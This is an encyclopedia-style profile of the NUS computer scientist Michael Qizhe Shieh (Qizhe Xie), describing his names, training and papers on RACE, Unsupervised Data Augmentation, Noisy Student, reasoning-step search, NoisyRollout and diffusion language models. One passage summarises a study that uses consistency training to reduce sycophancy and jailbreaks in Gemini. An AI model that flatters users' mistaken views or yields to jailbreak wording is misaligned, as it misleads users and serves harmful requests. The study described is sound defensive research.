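# Michael Qizhe Shieh (Qizhe Xie): career and research from Carnegie Mellon and Google Brain to the National University of Singapore

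## Who is Michael Qizhe Shieh, and how did he come to NUS?

Michael Qizhe Shieh (谢其哲), who published his earlier papers as Qizhe Xie, is an assistant professor in the Department of Computer Science at the National University of Singapore (NUS). He mainly studies large language models, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, which learn from a great deal of text to predict and produce language. He did his best-known work before he took this post, as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and a student researcher at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories. In those years he co-wrote the papers that introduced RACE, Unsupervised Data Augmentation and Noisy Student. RACE is a reading-comprehension test that takes its questions from exams written for people. Unsupervised Data Augmentation is a way to train models when few examples are labeled. Noisy Student set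 a record in image recognition in 2019.

The National University of Singapore's staff directory lists his research areas as machine learning and natural language processing, which is the use of computers to handle human language. He teaches courses on neural networks, deep learning for language, and language-model agents that reason. He has also served as an area chair at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine-learning conferences, where each area chair oversees the reviewing of a batch of submissions. His research group at NUS is the Tree and Rock AI Lab, or TRAIL.

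### His names

Shieh explains on his homepage that his original Chinese name is 谢其哲, spelled Qizhe Xie in Mandarin, and that he now publishes as Michael Qizhe Shieh "for easier pronunciation for non-Mandarin speakers". Xie and Shieh are both romanizations of the surname 谢. Searching for only one form of his name will miss part of his work. The switch took a year or two, and dblp, the standard computer science bibliography, still listed all his work under Qizhe Xie in May 2024.

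| Form of the name | Where a reader will meet it |
|---|---|
| Qizhe Xie | Papers from 2015 to 2021 and several from 2023; the heading of his entry in the NUS directory |
| Michael Qizhe Xie, Michael Xie | Some papers and conference records from 2023, and a paper of January 2024 |
| Michael Shieh | Several papers of 2024 |
| Michael Qizhe Shieh | Some papers of 2024 and his papers since; the text of the NUS directory entry |

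Shieh appears under three of these names in records of a single paper. In May 2023 he and six co-authors posted a study of reasoning in language models, which dblp records as *Decomposition Enhances Reasoning via Self-Evaluation Guided Decoding*, with Qizhe Xie as the last author. By October the paper was titled *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yuxi Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2023) and listed him as Michael Qizhe Xie. The NeurIPS conference page for the paper lists him as Michael Xie. The first author, Yuxi Xie, is a different person who often published with him in these years.

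### Shanghai, Pittsburgh and Google Brain

Shieh received his bachelor's degree in 2016 from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where he studied in the ACM Honored Class, a selective undergraduate computer science programme named after the Association for Computing Machinery. The class's *Hall of Fame* lists students who worked as teaching fellows in courses such as C++ programming and data structures. Shieh's earliest papers in dblp, a computer science bibliography, date from 2015, before he graduated. He wrote them with Kai Yu, a speech and dialogue researcher at the university, on dialogue state tracking, the task of working out what a user wants as a conversation goes along.

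He then moved to Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science. In 2018 he received a master's degree from its Language Technologies Institute, which works on translation, speech, search and other uses of computers to process human language. He received his doctorate in 2020 from the Machine Learning Department, which studies how computers learn from data of any kind. His adviser was Eduard Hovy, a computational linguist at Carnegie Mellon who has long worked on text summarisation, question answering and the representation of meaning. Hovy co-wrote nine of the conference and journal papers that dblp lists for Shieh between 2017 and 2020.

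Shieh worked at Google during his doctorate. The National University of Singapore describes this as two years of research at "Google DeepMind (previously Google Brain)", although Google merged Brain with DeepMind only in 2023. Shieh is more exact and calls himself a student researcher, who worked there with Quoc Le and Thang Luong. Neither account gives dates, but his papers narrow them down. His first paper with Le and Luong appeared in April 2019. That November, *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) listed Shieh at Google's Brain Team and only Hovy at Carnegie Mellon. Another paper with Le followed in March 2020.

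Le was one of the founding researchers of Google Brain and a co-inventor of sequence-to-sequence learning, which uses a neural network to convert one string of words into another and transformed machine translation. Minh-Thang (Thang) Luong had come to Google from Stanford, where he wrote his doctoral thesis on neural machine translation. Shieh also mentions a close collaborator, Zihang Dai, then a fellow doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon. Dai co-wrote the language models Transformer-XL and XLNet and later co-founded Elon Musk's company xAI. He and Shieh co-wrote seven conference papers from 2017 to 2021, more than Shieh has written with either Le or Luong.

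### The thesis and the cost of labels

Carnegie Mellon's record dates the thesis, *Towards Data-Efficient Machine Learning*, to 21 July 2020. The dblp entry, which credits the thesis to Qizhe Xie, gives 2021, but NUS also lists 2020 as the year of the degree.

The title refers to the difficulty of obtaining labelled examples, which pair an item with the answer a model should learn to give, such as a photograph with the word "dog" or a film review with the mark "positive". The web supplies unlabelled photographs and reviews in enormous amounts and almost for free, but people usually have to add the labels. Shah and Chen (2020), in *Semi-supervised learning (SSL)*, give the example of ImageNet, a collection of pictures used to train a generation of image-recognition systems. Its makers needed nearly two and a half years to label 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. Noisy Student used 300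 million images without human labels.

Labelling also has to start again with each new task, and larger models need more data. *Towards Data-Efficient Machine Learning* therefore looks for other information that can stand in for labels. Unlabelled examples can help if training pushes a model to make consistent predictions for similar items. Data from a related field can also help, because some of what a model learns there carries over. A designer can also build existing human knowledge into the model or supply it from a database. Shieh compared the algorithms on accuracy, how many kinds of task each one suits, whether several of them work together, and how much engineering each one takes, so that someone with a new task could choose among them.

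### From the doctorate to NUS

The biographies on the NUS sites and his homepage don't give the date Shieh joined the university or describe what he did after his thesis. For 2021, dblp lists only the thesis and the conference version of a paper from March 2020. It lists nothing for 2022, and new papers start again in May 2023. This leaves almost three years unaccounted for. He may still have been doing research in that time, since work inside a company often isn't published.

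The earliest paper to carry his NUS affiliation is by Yuxi Xie and colleagues. It was posted in May 2023, and its October version places him at the university. *Multi-Source Test-Time Adaptation as Dueling Bandits for Extractive Question Answering* (Ye, Xie and Ng, 2023), from June, also gives an NUS email address for him. In *Automatic Model Selection with Large Language Models for Reasoning*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2023) report running their first experiments in February and March 2023, and the whole team was at NUS apart from one co-author in Hong Kong. So he was probably working with people at NUS by the beginning of 2023, though the collaboration may have begun before his appointment, which could fall anywhere between the summer of 2020 and the middle of 2023.

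### Language models, benchmarks and rewards

His Google Brain papers were about how a model could learn from fewer labels. By 2023 he had moved to a new subject, and his first papers from NUS were about how to get better answers from a language model that a company had already trained.

Such a model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model tends to do better on multi-step problems if the prompt asks for the working as well as the answer, but a mistake in an early step carries into the later ones. Yuxi Xie and colleagues tried to catch such mistakes as they occur. Their program uses the model to generate several versions of the next step. It then prompts the same model with a multiple-choice question about whether each step is correct, and uses the probability of the answer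 "correct" as that step's grade. The program combines this grade with the probability the model originally gave the step, keeps some of the better-scoring partial solutions, and continues from them.

The study tested whether this helps on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One of them, GSM8K, consists of primary-school math word problems, and the score is the percentage of correct final answers. With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, the usual method of having the model solve each problem with a short program scored 72.0%. The step-by-step grading raised this to 80.2%. When both methods could sample many solutions and settle on an answer among them, the usual method scored 80.4% and the step-by-step grading scored 85.5%.

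Raising the score from 80.4% to 85.5% took about 550,000 tokens, compared with 7,400 for the older method. Yuxi Xie and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison using similar amounts of computation, with Meta's smaller Llama 2 model. The grading method still scored higher on GSM8K, by 46.1% to 41.8%, but on common-sense questions it scored lower than ordinary step-by-step prompting. The method looks useful for arithmetic, where a single step is plainly right or wrong, but the case for it elsewhere is weaker.

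Zhao and colleagues tested a different idea on the same benchmark. A language model can reason in ordinary prose or write a Python program to do the calculation, and each approach fails on problems that the other gets right. Prose is better for interpreting a question, and programs are better for calculation. So they had the model solve each problem both ways and choose between the answers when they differed. With Codex, prose alone scored 64.4% on GSM8K, programs alone 71.5%, and choosing between them 74.7%. They also proved that the model can pick the better approach less than half of the time and still beat both, provided it is right on the problems where the two differ most, because a wrong choice matters little where they do about equally well. With GPT-4 and repeated sampling, the score reached 96.8%, a record at the time, which left hardly any room for improvement on GSM8K.

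The paper with Hai Ye and Hwee Tou Ng is about learning from rewards, an idea that recurs throughout Shieh's later work. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well, so the model needs only scores for its own attempts, not correct answers to copy. Ye and colleagues studied a simpler related problem, the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, in which a gambler must play several machines to find out which pays best. In their version, the machines were question-answering models, each trained on a different kind of text, and the reward was a user's approval. They wanted to find out which model would do best on a new kind of text after learning from its users' feedback.

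In the basic version, one model answers a batch of questions at a time. It earns a reward of 1 for an answer the user accepts and 0 for any other. The program selects the model with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the number of questions so far and n the number that this model has answered. The first part favours models that have done well. The second is large for models that have had few turns, so that an unlucky start does not rule out a good one. After each batch the selected model learns from its rewarded answers, and the others have no effect on it.

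In the version that Ye and colleagues proposed, two models answer the same question, the user says which answer is better, and both models learn from the preferred one. This worked better than the strong alternatives they tried on six sets of questions. In these tests, a program stood in for users by comparing each answer with the known correct one. Its feedback was more reliable than most people's would be, although the team also examined the effect of errors in the preferences. They suggested that the method might later be used for alignment, the training of language models to behave as people want, which they considered necessary partly because it makes systems safer.

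## What did he work on at Carnegie Mellon and Google Brain?

Shieh's best-known papers appeared between 2017 and 2020. He helped make RACE at Carnegie Mellon and led the work on Unsupervised Data Augmentation and Noisy Student at Google Brain. Newer models have long since beaten the scores in all three papers, but researchers still use some of the ideas.

### RACE, a reading test from school exams

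In *RACE* (2017), Shieh and four colleagues turned the English exams of Chinese school pupils aged 12 to 18 into a reading test for computer programs. Shieh is the second author, but the paper credits him and the first author, Guokun Lai, with equal contributions. The others are Hanxiao Liu, Yiming Yang and Hovy.

Several large reading tests for programs already existed, and on some, programs had nearly matched people's scores. Lai and colleagues thought those tests were too easy. The correct answer was usually a string of words copied from the passage, so a program could often find it by looking for the sentence that best matched the question. Many of the questions were also faulty, because software or paid crowdworkers had written them. Teachers write exam questions to test whether someone has understood a text, and many old exams exist.

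The team collected 519,878 questions from three free public websites in China. It removed questions that didn't have exactly four options, material that relied on a picture or table, and duplicate passages. It also removed questions containing the words "underlined" or "paragraph", since the plain text had lost that formatting. One site stored its answers as images, so the team read them with two text-recognition programs and discarded any answer on which the two disagreed. This left 97,687 questions on 27,933 passages, less than a fifth of the original number of questions.

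Each question has four possible answers, one of them correct, and the examiners wrote the answers in their own words. In one passage, set in England when recipients paid the postage, a girl called Alice hands back a letter and says she can't afford it. A stranger pays, and she then tells him that there is nothing in the letter, because her fiancé had put signs on the envelope to show that he was well and had found work. One question is why she handed the letter back. A program that matches words will probably choose the answer that she had no money, since she says so. The correct answer is that she already knew the letter's message.

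Crowdworkers sorted 500 of the questions by what it took to answer them. About 59% needed some reasoning, compared with about 21% in SQuAD, a popular test built from Wikipedia articles. The programs of 2017 did badly, as these percentages of correct answers show:

| | Middle school | High school | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24.6 | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| Matching words | 37.3 | 30.4 | 32.2 |
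| Best neural network | 43.7 | 44.2 | 44.1 |
| Crowdworkers | 85.1 | 69.4 | 73.3 |
| Highest possible score | 95.4 | 94.2 | 94.5 |

The 94.5% in the last row, which Lai and colleagues call the "ceiling" of human performance, is the share of questions they judged to be unambiguous and to have a correct answer, not a score anyone achieved. The crowdworkers, who were paid a dollar or less per passage, scored 73.3%, and the team could not tell how carefully they had read. A careful reader would probably have done better, so the gap between programs and people was at least 29 points and at most about 50.

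The gap closed quickly. OpenAI's first GPT model scored 59.0% and Dai's XLNet 81.75%, according to HyperAI's *Question Answering On Race*. Papers With Code 2's *Reading Comprehension on RACE* lists scores of 90.9% from September 2019 and 91.4% from November 2020, the latter about three points below the highest possible score. These models were trained on RACE's own training questions. GPT-3, given only a few worked examples in its prompt, scored 46.8% on the high-school part.

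RACE is no longer a useful measure of the best models. GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models now well out of date, correctly answered about 99% of the questions in SARA, another reading test, according to *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Estimating the Reading Comprehension Question Difficulty* (2025). School students averaged 87.6% on the same test. SARA covers more basic skills than RACE, such as vocabulary and word recognition, so the comparison is loose. RACE has also become a subject of research. *EMBRACE* (2023) evaluates and modifies the 3,498 questions in RACE's high-school test set. The Tree and Rock AI Lab points out that MMLU and MATH, two later benchmarks for language models, also use exam questions.

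### Unsupervised Data Augmentation

RACE came with nearly 100,000 answers because teachers had already written them. Most tasks have no such supply of answers, so semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones. One way to use the unlabelled examples is consistency training. For instance, the model's predictions for an unlabelled film review and a reworded copy of it should match, so training can penalise the model when they differ.

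Earlier methods mostly made the altered copy by adding simple noise, such as small random changes to an image's pixels. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie et al., 2019) used stronger and more realistic alterations, which researchers had mainly applied to labelled examples. Shieh is the first of its five authors, followed by Dai, Hovy, Luong and Le. The paper appeared in April 2019, and the NeurIPS conference published it in 2020.

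The method, UDA for short, trains a model to make the following quantity as small as possible:

J(θ) = E[−log p_θ(f\*(x₁) | x₁)] + λ · E[CE(p_θ̃(y | x₂) ‖ p_θ(y | x̂))]

- θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the model, and J(θ) is the total loss.
- E means an average, in the first term over the labelled examples and in the second over the unlabelled examples and their altered copies.
- x₁ is a labelled example and f\*(x₁) is its correct label.
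- p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to label y for example x.
- x₂ is an unlabelled example and x̂ is an altered copy of it.
- θ̃ is a frozen copy of the current θ.
- CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch between two sets of probabilities. CE(p ‖ q) is −Σ p(y) log q(y), added up over all the labels y, and for a given p it is smallest when q equals p.
- λ is the weight of the second term, which the team set to 1 in most experiments.

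The first term is the supervised loss, which is small when the model gives a high probability to the correct label. The second is the consistency loss. Suppose the model gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive, but gives the reworded copy only 0.6. The cross-entropy is then −0.9 ln 0.6 − 0.1 ln 0.4, or about 0.55. It would fall to about 0.33 if the copy also got 0.9. Because θ̃ is frozen, training moves the prediction for the copy towards the prediction for the original. The supervised loss is needed as well, because a model could be perfectly consistent by calling every review positive.

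For text, the team mainly used back-translation. One program translates an English sentence into French and another translates it back, which usually changes the wording but keeps the meaning. The team sampled the words partly at random, because the paraphrases come out identical with no randomness and barely readable with too much. For images, the team used RandAugment, which picks at random from a list of operations such as rotating, shifting, sharpening or changing the colours.

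Xie and colleagues also give a simplified mathematical argument for why better alterations save labels. Imagine every possible example as a dot, with a line between two dots if an alteration can turn one into the other. If alterations never change the correct label, all the dots in a connected group share a label, and one labelled example is enough to settle the whole group. Let Pᵢ be the probability that a random example falls in group i. After m labelled examples, the chance that a new example falls in a group without any label is

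Σ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)^m.

With five labels, this comes to about 3% for two equally likely groups and 59% for ten. More varied alterations connect more dots, which leaves fewer groups. However, real alterations sometimes change the label, so the argument is more useful for explaining the idea than for predicting actual error rates.

UDA's most striking result was on IMDb, a set of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. With only 20 labelled reviews, the model misclassified 4.20% of the test reviews, compared with 4.32% for the previous best model, which had 25,000 labelled reviews. UDA also learned from unlabelled reviews, 50,000 of them according to Xie and Luong (2019), in *Advancing Semi-supervised Learning with Unsupervised Data Augmentation*, a post on Google's research blog.

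Much of this accuracy came from the starting model, BERT, a Google language model already trained on a great deal of text, which the team had trained further on unlabelled reviews. With the same 20 labels and no UDA, this model had an error rate of 6.50%. A network that started from random numbers had an error rate of 43.27% without UDA and 25.23% with it. UDA therefore helped in both cases, but 20 labels were enough only for the model that had already been trained on text. Finer distinctions also took more labels. When predicting a Yelp review's rating on a five-point scale, UDA with 2,500 labels had an error rate of 32.08%, compared with 29.32% for BERT with all 650,000 labels.

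CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures in ten categories. With 250 labels, UDA had an error rate of 5.43% on it, about half the 11.08% of MixMatch, a strong rival method from the same year. With 4,000 labels, its error rate was 4.32%, almost the same as the 4.23% of ordinary training with all 50,000 labels and the same image alterations. But UDA needed many unlabelled pictures. When the team kept the 250 labels and cut the unlabelled pictures from 50,000 to 10,000, the error rate rose to 23.17%.

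CIFAR-10 has since become much easier. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on top of DINOv2, a model already trained on a very large collection of images, without changing DINOv2 itself. The classifier, trained with fairly few labels and no unlabelled images, was right 91.7% of the time.

Researchers have since found a new use for consistency training in language models. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) cites UDA as one of the forerunners of its method. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, and a jailbreak is a way of wording a harmful request so that a model fulfils it. In both cases the model often responds well to the plain question but badly once someone adds misleading text. Irpan and colleagues treat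 the version with the added text as the altered copy and train the model to respond as it would to the plain one. This made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash less prone to both problems, but the method can't teach a model good behaviour that it doesn't already show on the plain question.

### Noisy Student

In UDA, the model being trained supplies its own targets for the unlabelled examples. Early in training, its predictions are poor and spread over many categories, and consistency training can then hinder its learning. Shieh and his colleagues ran into this problem on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. For Noisy Student, they therefore trained a good model on the labelled images first and used it to produce the targets for a second model. Shieh is again the first author, with Luong, Hovy and Le as co-authors. The paper appeared in 2020 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

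The method has four steps:

1. Train a first model, the teacher, on the labelled images.
2. Have the teacher predict the category of each unlabelled image. These predictions are pseudo-labels, and they can take the form of a single category or of probabilities for all the categories.
3. Train a second model, the student, on the labelled and pseudo-labelled images together. The student is at least as large as the teacher and trains under noise.
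4. Make the student the new teacher and go back to step 2.

To add noise, RandAugment distorts the student's images, dropout switches off random units in its network, and stochastic depth skips random layers. The teacher makes the pseudo-labels from undistorted images with its whole network. The student then has to match those labels from distorted images, with parts of its own network missing.

Here is a small example with three unlabelled photographs. All the probabilities are invented.

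| Photograph | Dog | Cat | Fox | All 997 other categories | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Keep |
| B | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Keep |
| C | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.75, with none above 0.12 | Discard |

The team kept only images for which the highest probability was above 0.3, so photograph C, which probably shows something outside the categories, drops out. The student then receives photograph B, rotated and darkened, and gives it 0.45 for dog and 0.40 for cat. Training adjusts the student so that its prediction for cat rises towards the teacher's 0.60 and that for dog falls towards 0.25. In the next round the student becomes the teacher, receives the clear photograph, and might give cat 0.80. If the animal is a fox, the same process will raise the probability it gives to the wrong category.

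In the real experiment, the labelled images were ImageNet's 1.3 million. The unlabelled ones came from JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million images, whose own labels the team ignored. A small model sorted these images into categories, and the team took up to 130,000 per category, copying some where a category had too few. The first teacher had 66 million adjustable numbers and the students had 480 million. The first student reached 87.6% accuracy on ImageNet, the second 88.1%, and the third, which was trained with more unlabelled images at each step, 88.4%. The previous record of 86.4% was set by a model trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images with hashtags as labels.

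The method helped more on three harder sets of images. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that other models tend to get wrong. ImageNet-C adds blur, fog, snow and other damage to ordinary pictures, and its score is an error rate relative to an older network, AlexNet. ImageNet-P changes pictures slightly and measures how often the model's answer flips, again relative to AlexNet.

| Test | Previous best | Same network without Noisy Student | With Noisy Student |
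|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy (higher is better) | 86.4% | 85.5% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy (higher is better) | 61.0% | 49.6% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet-C, error score (lower is better) | 45.7 | 47.5 | 30.0 |
| ImageNet-P, flip score (lower is better) | 27.8 | 27.2 | 14.2 |

The ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P scores in the table are for images of the same size. With larger images, Noisy Student reached 28.3 and 12.2, the figures that the paper highlights. Some RandAugment operations, such as changing brightness and contrast, resemble the damage in ImageNet-C, but they can't explain the difference between the last two columns because the network without Noisy Student was also trained with RandAugment. The model remained weak against deliberate attacks. When the team used a strong method to calculate tiny changes to images that would mislead it, its accuracy was only 4.4%, up from 1.1%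 without Noisy Student.

To find out how much the noise mattered, the team trained a smaller network with and without it. This network scored 84.0% with labelled images alone, and Noisy Student raised that to 85.1%. Accuracy was 84.6% without the image distortions on the unlabelled images and 84.3% without any of the three kinds of noise on them, so most of the gain depended on the noise. In a second test, with only 1.3 million unlabelled images, removing the noise eliminated the gain. These differences are about a point or less, but accuracy fell each time the team removed some of the noise. Adding noise to the teacher also made the results worse.

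Few other laboratories could have repeated the full experiment. JFT isn't public, training the largest model once took six days on 2,048 cores of Google's own AI chips, and the record took three rounds of training. But the team released its code and trained models, and it also tested the method on YFCC100M, a public image collection. A network that scored 85.0% with labeled images alone reached 86.2% with YFCC100M and 86.4% with JFT. Another mid-sized network did almost as well with a sixteenth of the JFT images as with all of them. So the method doesn't depend on private data, though the team didn't show that it could reach the 88.4% record without it.

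The main weakness of a fixed teacher is that the student learns its mistakes. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2020), on which Shieh is the third of five authors, addresses this by continuing to train the teacher, rewarding it when its pseudo-labels improve the student's results on labelled images. This sequel to Noisy Student uses the same JFT images and trains the teacher partly with UDA. It raised the ImageNet record to 90.2%, but training took about 11 days on 2,048 cores. The method also needs more memory than ordinary pseudo-labelling, and *Self Meta Pseudo Labels* (2022) proposes using a single model as both teacher and student.

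Shieh's lab says that Google Search and AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, also used Noisy Student. The case for semi-supervised learning in image recognition has weakened, because developers now usually start from a model already trained on millions or billions of images. Zhang and colleagues tested four newer semi-supervised methods on such models and found that training on a few labelled images alone often worked just as well. They then went back to pseudo-labels, which they made by training several different models on the labelled images and combining their predictions for the unlabelled ones. A final model trained on these pseudo-labels beat the existing methods on most of their tasks. Work on the problem continues, and *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation* (2026) still cites Noisy Student.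 Shieh's group returned to noise in training in 2025 with NoisyRollout, a method for models that reason about images.

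## What does his NUS group study, and who works in it?

Shieh's group, the Tree and Rock AI Lab (TRAIL), mostly studies how to train language models and improve their reasoning. Its stated aim is "democratizing effective and efficient AI models and systems". It also wants to explore directions that might "fundamentally change how AIs experience and relate to the world", but doesn't explain what those are. His profile on the site of WING, another NUS research group, lists his interests as the architecture and evaluation of language models, the objectives used to train them, and their reasoning.

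TRAIL's publication list includes 20 papers from his NUS years, dated May 2023 to September 2025. Shieh is the last author of 13 of them, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher. Several of the 20 are about safety, and others are about long documents, computer code and model testing.

### Members and collaborators

The lab's member list names four people besides Shieh, though it may be out of date, since the newest publication on the site is from September 2025. Jinjie Ni, a research fellow, received his doctorate from Nanyang Technological University in 2023 and worked with another NUS professor, Yang You, before joining Shieh. Hannah Brown and Esther Gan are doctoral students. Shieh co-advises Brown with Kenji Kawaguchi, who leads the university's Deep Learning Lab, and Gan with Min-Yen Kan, who leads WING, a group working on language processing and information retrieval.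 Yiran Zhao appears as an affiliated member.

The list leaves out at least one student, Xiangyan Liu, a joint first author of NoisyRollout who describes himself on his homepage as a second-year doctoral student advised by Shieh. Yuxi Xie wrote several papers with Shieh but was a student in Kan's group. She defended her thesis in May 2026, and in *Yuxi Xie Defends Her Ph.D. Thesis on Closed-Loop Scaling* (2026), WING thanks Shieh as one of her collaborators.

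The group also works closely with Sea AI Lab, a company lab in Singapore. Sea AI Lab researchers Tianyu Pang, Chao Du and Longxu Dou co-wrote both NoisyRollout and the group's main study of diffusion language models.

### Choosing between reasoning steps

The 2023 paper in which a model grades its own reasoning steps calls its method self-evaluation guided beam search. A beam is a partial solution that the program keeps and continues. Yuxi Xie and colleagues score a partial solution by multiplying together, for all its steps so far,

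P^λ · C^(1−λ).

P is the probability that the model gave the step when writing it, C is the grade it gave the step afterwards, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between them. If λ is 0.5, a step with a probability of 0.6 and a grade of 0.3 scores about 0.42, while a step with a probability of 0.3 and a grade of 0.8 scores about 0.49, so the second step is more likely to be kept. The program chooses which steps to keep partly at random, favoring higher scores, so that it doesn't commit to a single line of reasoning too early.

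With OpenAI's Codex, the method raised accuracy on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, from 58.6% to 64.2%. On StrategyQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it raised accuracy from 73.2% to 77.2% but used about 11,600 tokens, compared with 60 for ordinary prompting. It made almost no difference on two tests where Codex already scored above 96%, because Codex's high confidence meant it generated similar steps each time, which gave the program few alternatives to choose from.

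### Reinforcement learning with distorted images

Beam search leaves the model unchanged. By 2025 the group was instead training models to reason, using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Much of this work is on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models can misread a diagram or reason badly about it.

Liu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *NoisyRollout*, built on a common training method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts each question several times. An attempt earns a reward r of 1 if it gives the right answer in the required format, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then calculates the attempt's advantage:

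A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

In NoisyRollout, half of the attempts use a copy of the image with random grain added. If a model would solve a geometry problem in all 12 attempts from the clean diagram, ordinary GRPO would gain nothing from that problem. If six of the attempts use the grainy diagram instead, and three of those fail, the average reward is 0.75. Each of the nine successes then has an advantage of about 0.58 and each of the three failures has one of about −1.73, so the model can learn from the problem.

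The method updates the model's weights as if all 12 attempts were responses to the clean image. The model therefore becomes more likely to use reasoning that worked even with a distorted image, and less likely to repeat the misreadings. Noisy Student instead trained on distorted images with labels made from clean ones.

Attempts made from grainy images can become very different from what the model would write about the clean ones, which makes training unstable. The team therefore reduced the distortion as training went on.

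The main experiment used about 2,100 geometry problems and a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The table gives accuracy on five other tests. Ordinary GRPO and NoisyRollout both used 12 attempts per question.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | NoisyRollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 46.2% | 50.8% | 53.2% |
| MathVision | 25.0% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
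| MathVista | 67.5% | 70.5% | 72.6% |
| WeMath | 63.1% | 67.4% | 69.6% |
| HallusionBench | 64.6% | 69.8% | 72.1% |

NoisyRollout beat ordinary GRPO by 1.2 to 2.4 points with no extra training compute. The improvement on HallusionBench, which tests whether a model sees an image correctly, is smaller when measured against the untrained model's best score. That model scored 71.2% when it answered directly without writing out any reasoning, and training added only about a point to that. The method helped a larger model less. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same geometry problems, the advantage over ordinary GRPO ranged from zero on MathVerse to 1.2 points on HallusionBench.

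The same three lead authors also looked for better training questions. *SynthRL* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) starts with about 8,000 mathematics questions with images. The team picked those that the model already solved in at least 12 of 16 attempts, since it had little left to learn from them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not shown the answers, then rewrote each one as a harder question with the same answer. The team kept a new question only if the model still reached the original answer in at least four of 16 attempts, and at least two fewer than for the original question.

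This produced 3,380 new questions. Adding them to the training set raised accuracy by 1.9 points on MathVerse, 2.0 on WeMath and 1.3 on DynaMath, compared with training on the original questions alone. Wu and colleagues call the checking step "guaranteed", but a question can pass even when three quarters of the model's attempts give a different answer. They also reported each model's scores from the training checkpoint with the best average on the five tests, which probably makes all the scores a little too high.

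### Diffusion language models and the shortage of text

The lab's research on diffusion language models addresses a shortage of text, much as Unsupervised Data Augmentation and Noisy Student addressed a shortage of labels. Computing power is growing faster than the supply of good new writing, so developers may have to train their models on the same text many times. Each pass through the text is called an epoch, and ordinary language models gain little after the first few.

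An ordinary, or autoregressive, model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model learns by filling gaps. Training picks a random masking rate t between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability t, and has the model predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. It tries to make this quantity small, on average over many random choices:

(1/t) · Σ −log p(hidden token | visible tokens).

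The sum runs over the hidden tokens, and the factor 1/t compensates for having fewer of them when t is low. To generate text, the model starts with a row of masks and fills them in over several passes.

A text of ten tokens gives an autoregressive model the same ten predictions to learn in every epoch. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to mask that text, so a diffusion model gets a somewhat different prediction task each time.

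In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), Ni, Liu and colleagues, with Shieh as last author, tested how much this helps. They trained pairs of one-billion-parameter models, one diffusion and one autoregressive, with the same settings. Each model trained on 96 billion tokens in total, but the amount of distinct text ranged from 0.5 billion tokens, repeated many times, to the full 96 billion. When distinct text was scarcest, the diffusion model started behind and then overtook the autoregressive one. With more than about 1.5 billion distinct tokens, it had not overtaken by the end of the run. A diffusion model with 0.5 billion distinct tokens did about as well as an autoregressive model with 1.5 billion, which is the basis for the claim that diffusion gets three times as much out of the data. In further tests with up to 8 billion parameters, larger diffusion models overtook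 sooner.

In the longest of these runs, a diffusion model was trained for 480 passes over the same billion tokens. It scored 56% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short passage, compared with 41% for the autoregressive model. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the diffusion model scored 33% and the autoregressive model 29%. Both tests have four options per question, so guessing would give 25%, and neither model had learned much of what MMLU tests. The team also trained a larger pair of models on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 epochs, and the diffusion model again did better.

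Ni and colleagues estimate that diffusion models need at least 100 times as much computation in training to reach their full potential. If they make one pass per token, they also need between 16 and 4,700 times as much to write texts of 16 to 4,096 tokens, although much of that work can run in parallel. This is an odd direction for a lab that wants to make efficient models widely available, unless data is scarcer than computation. The team also warns that repeating the training text so often makes a model more likely to memorise it, which calls for stricter privacy and safety checks.

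Other researchers have also found that diffusion models benefit more from repetition than autoregressive models do. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that repeated text was almost as useful as new text for up to 100 epochs with diffusion models, compared with about four with autoregressive models. Ni nevertheless criticised that study in August 2025 for its loss formula, its metrics and unfair settings for the autoregressive models. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that an autoregressive model began to overfit after 14,000 training steps, while a diffusion model was still improving at 20,000. However, the diffusion model was larger, which might explain the difference.

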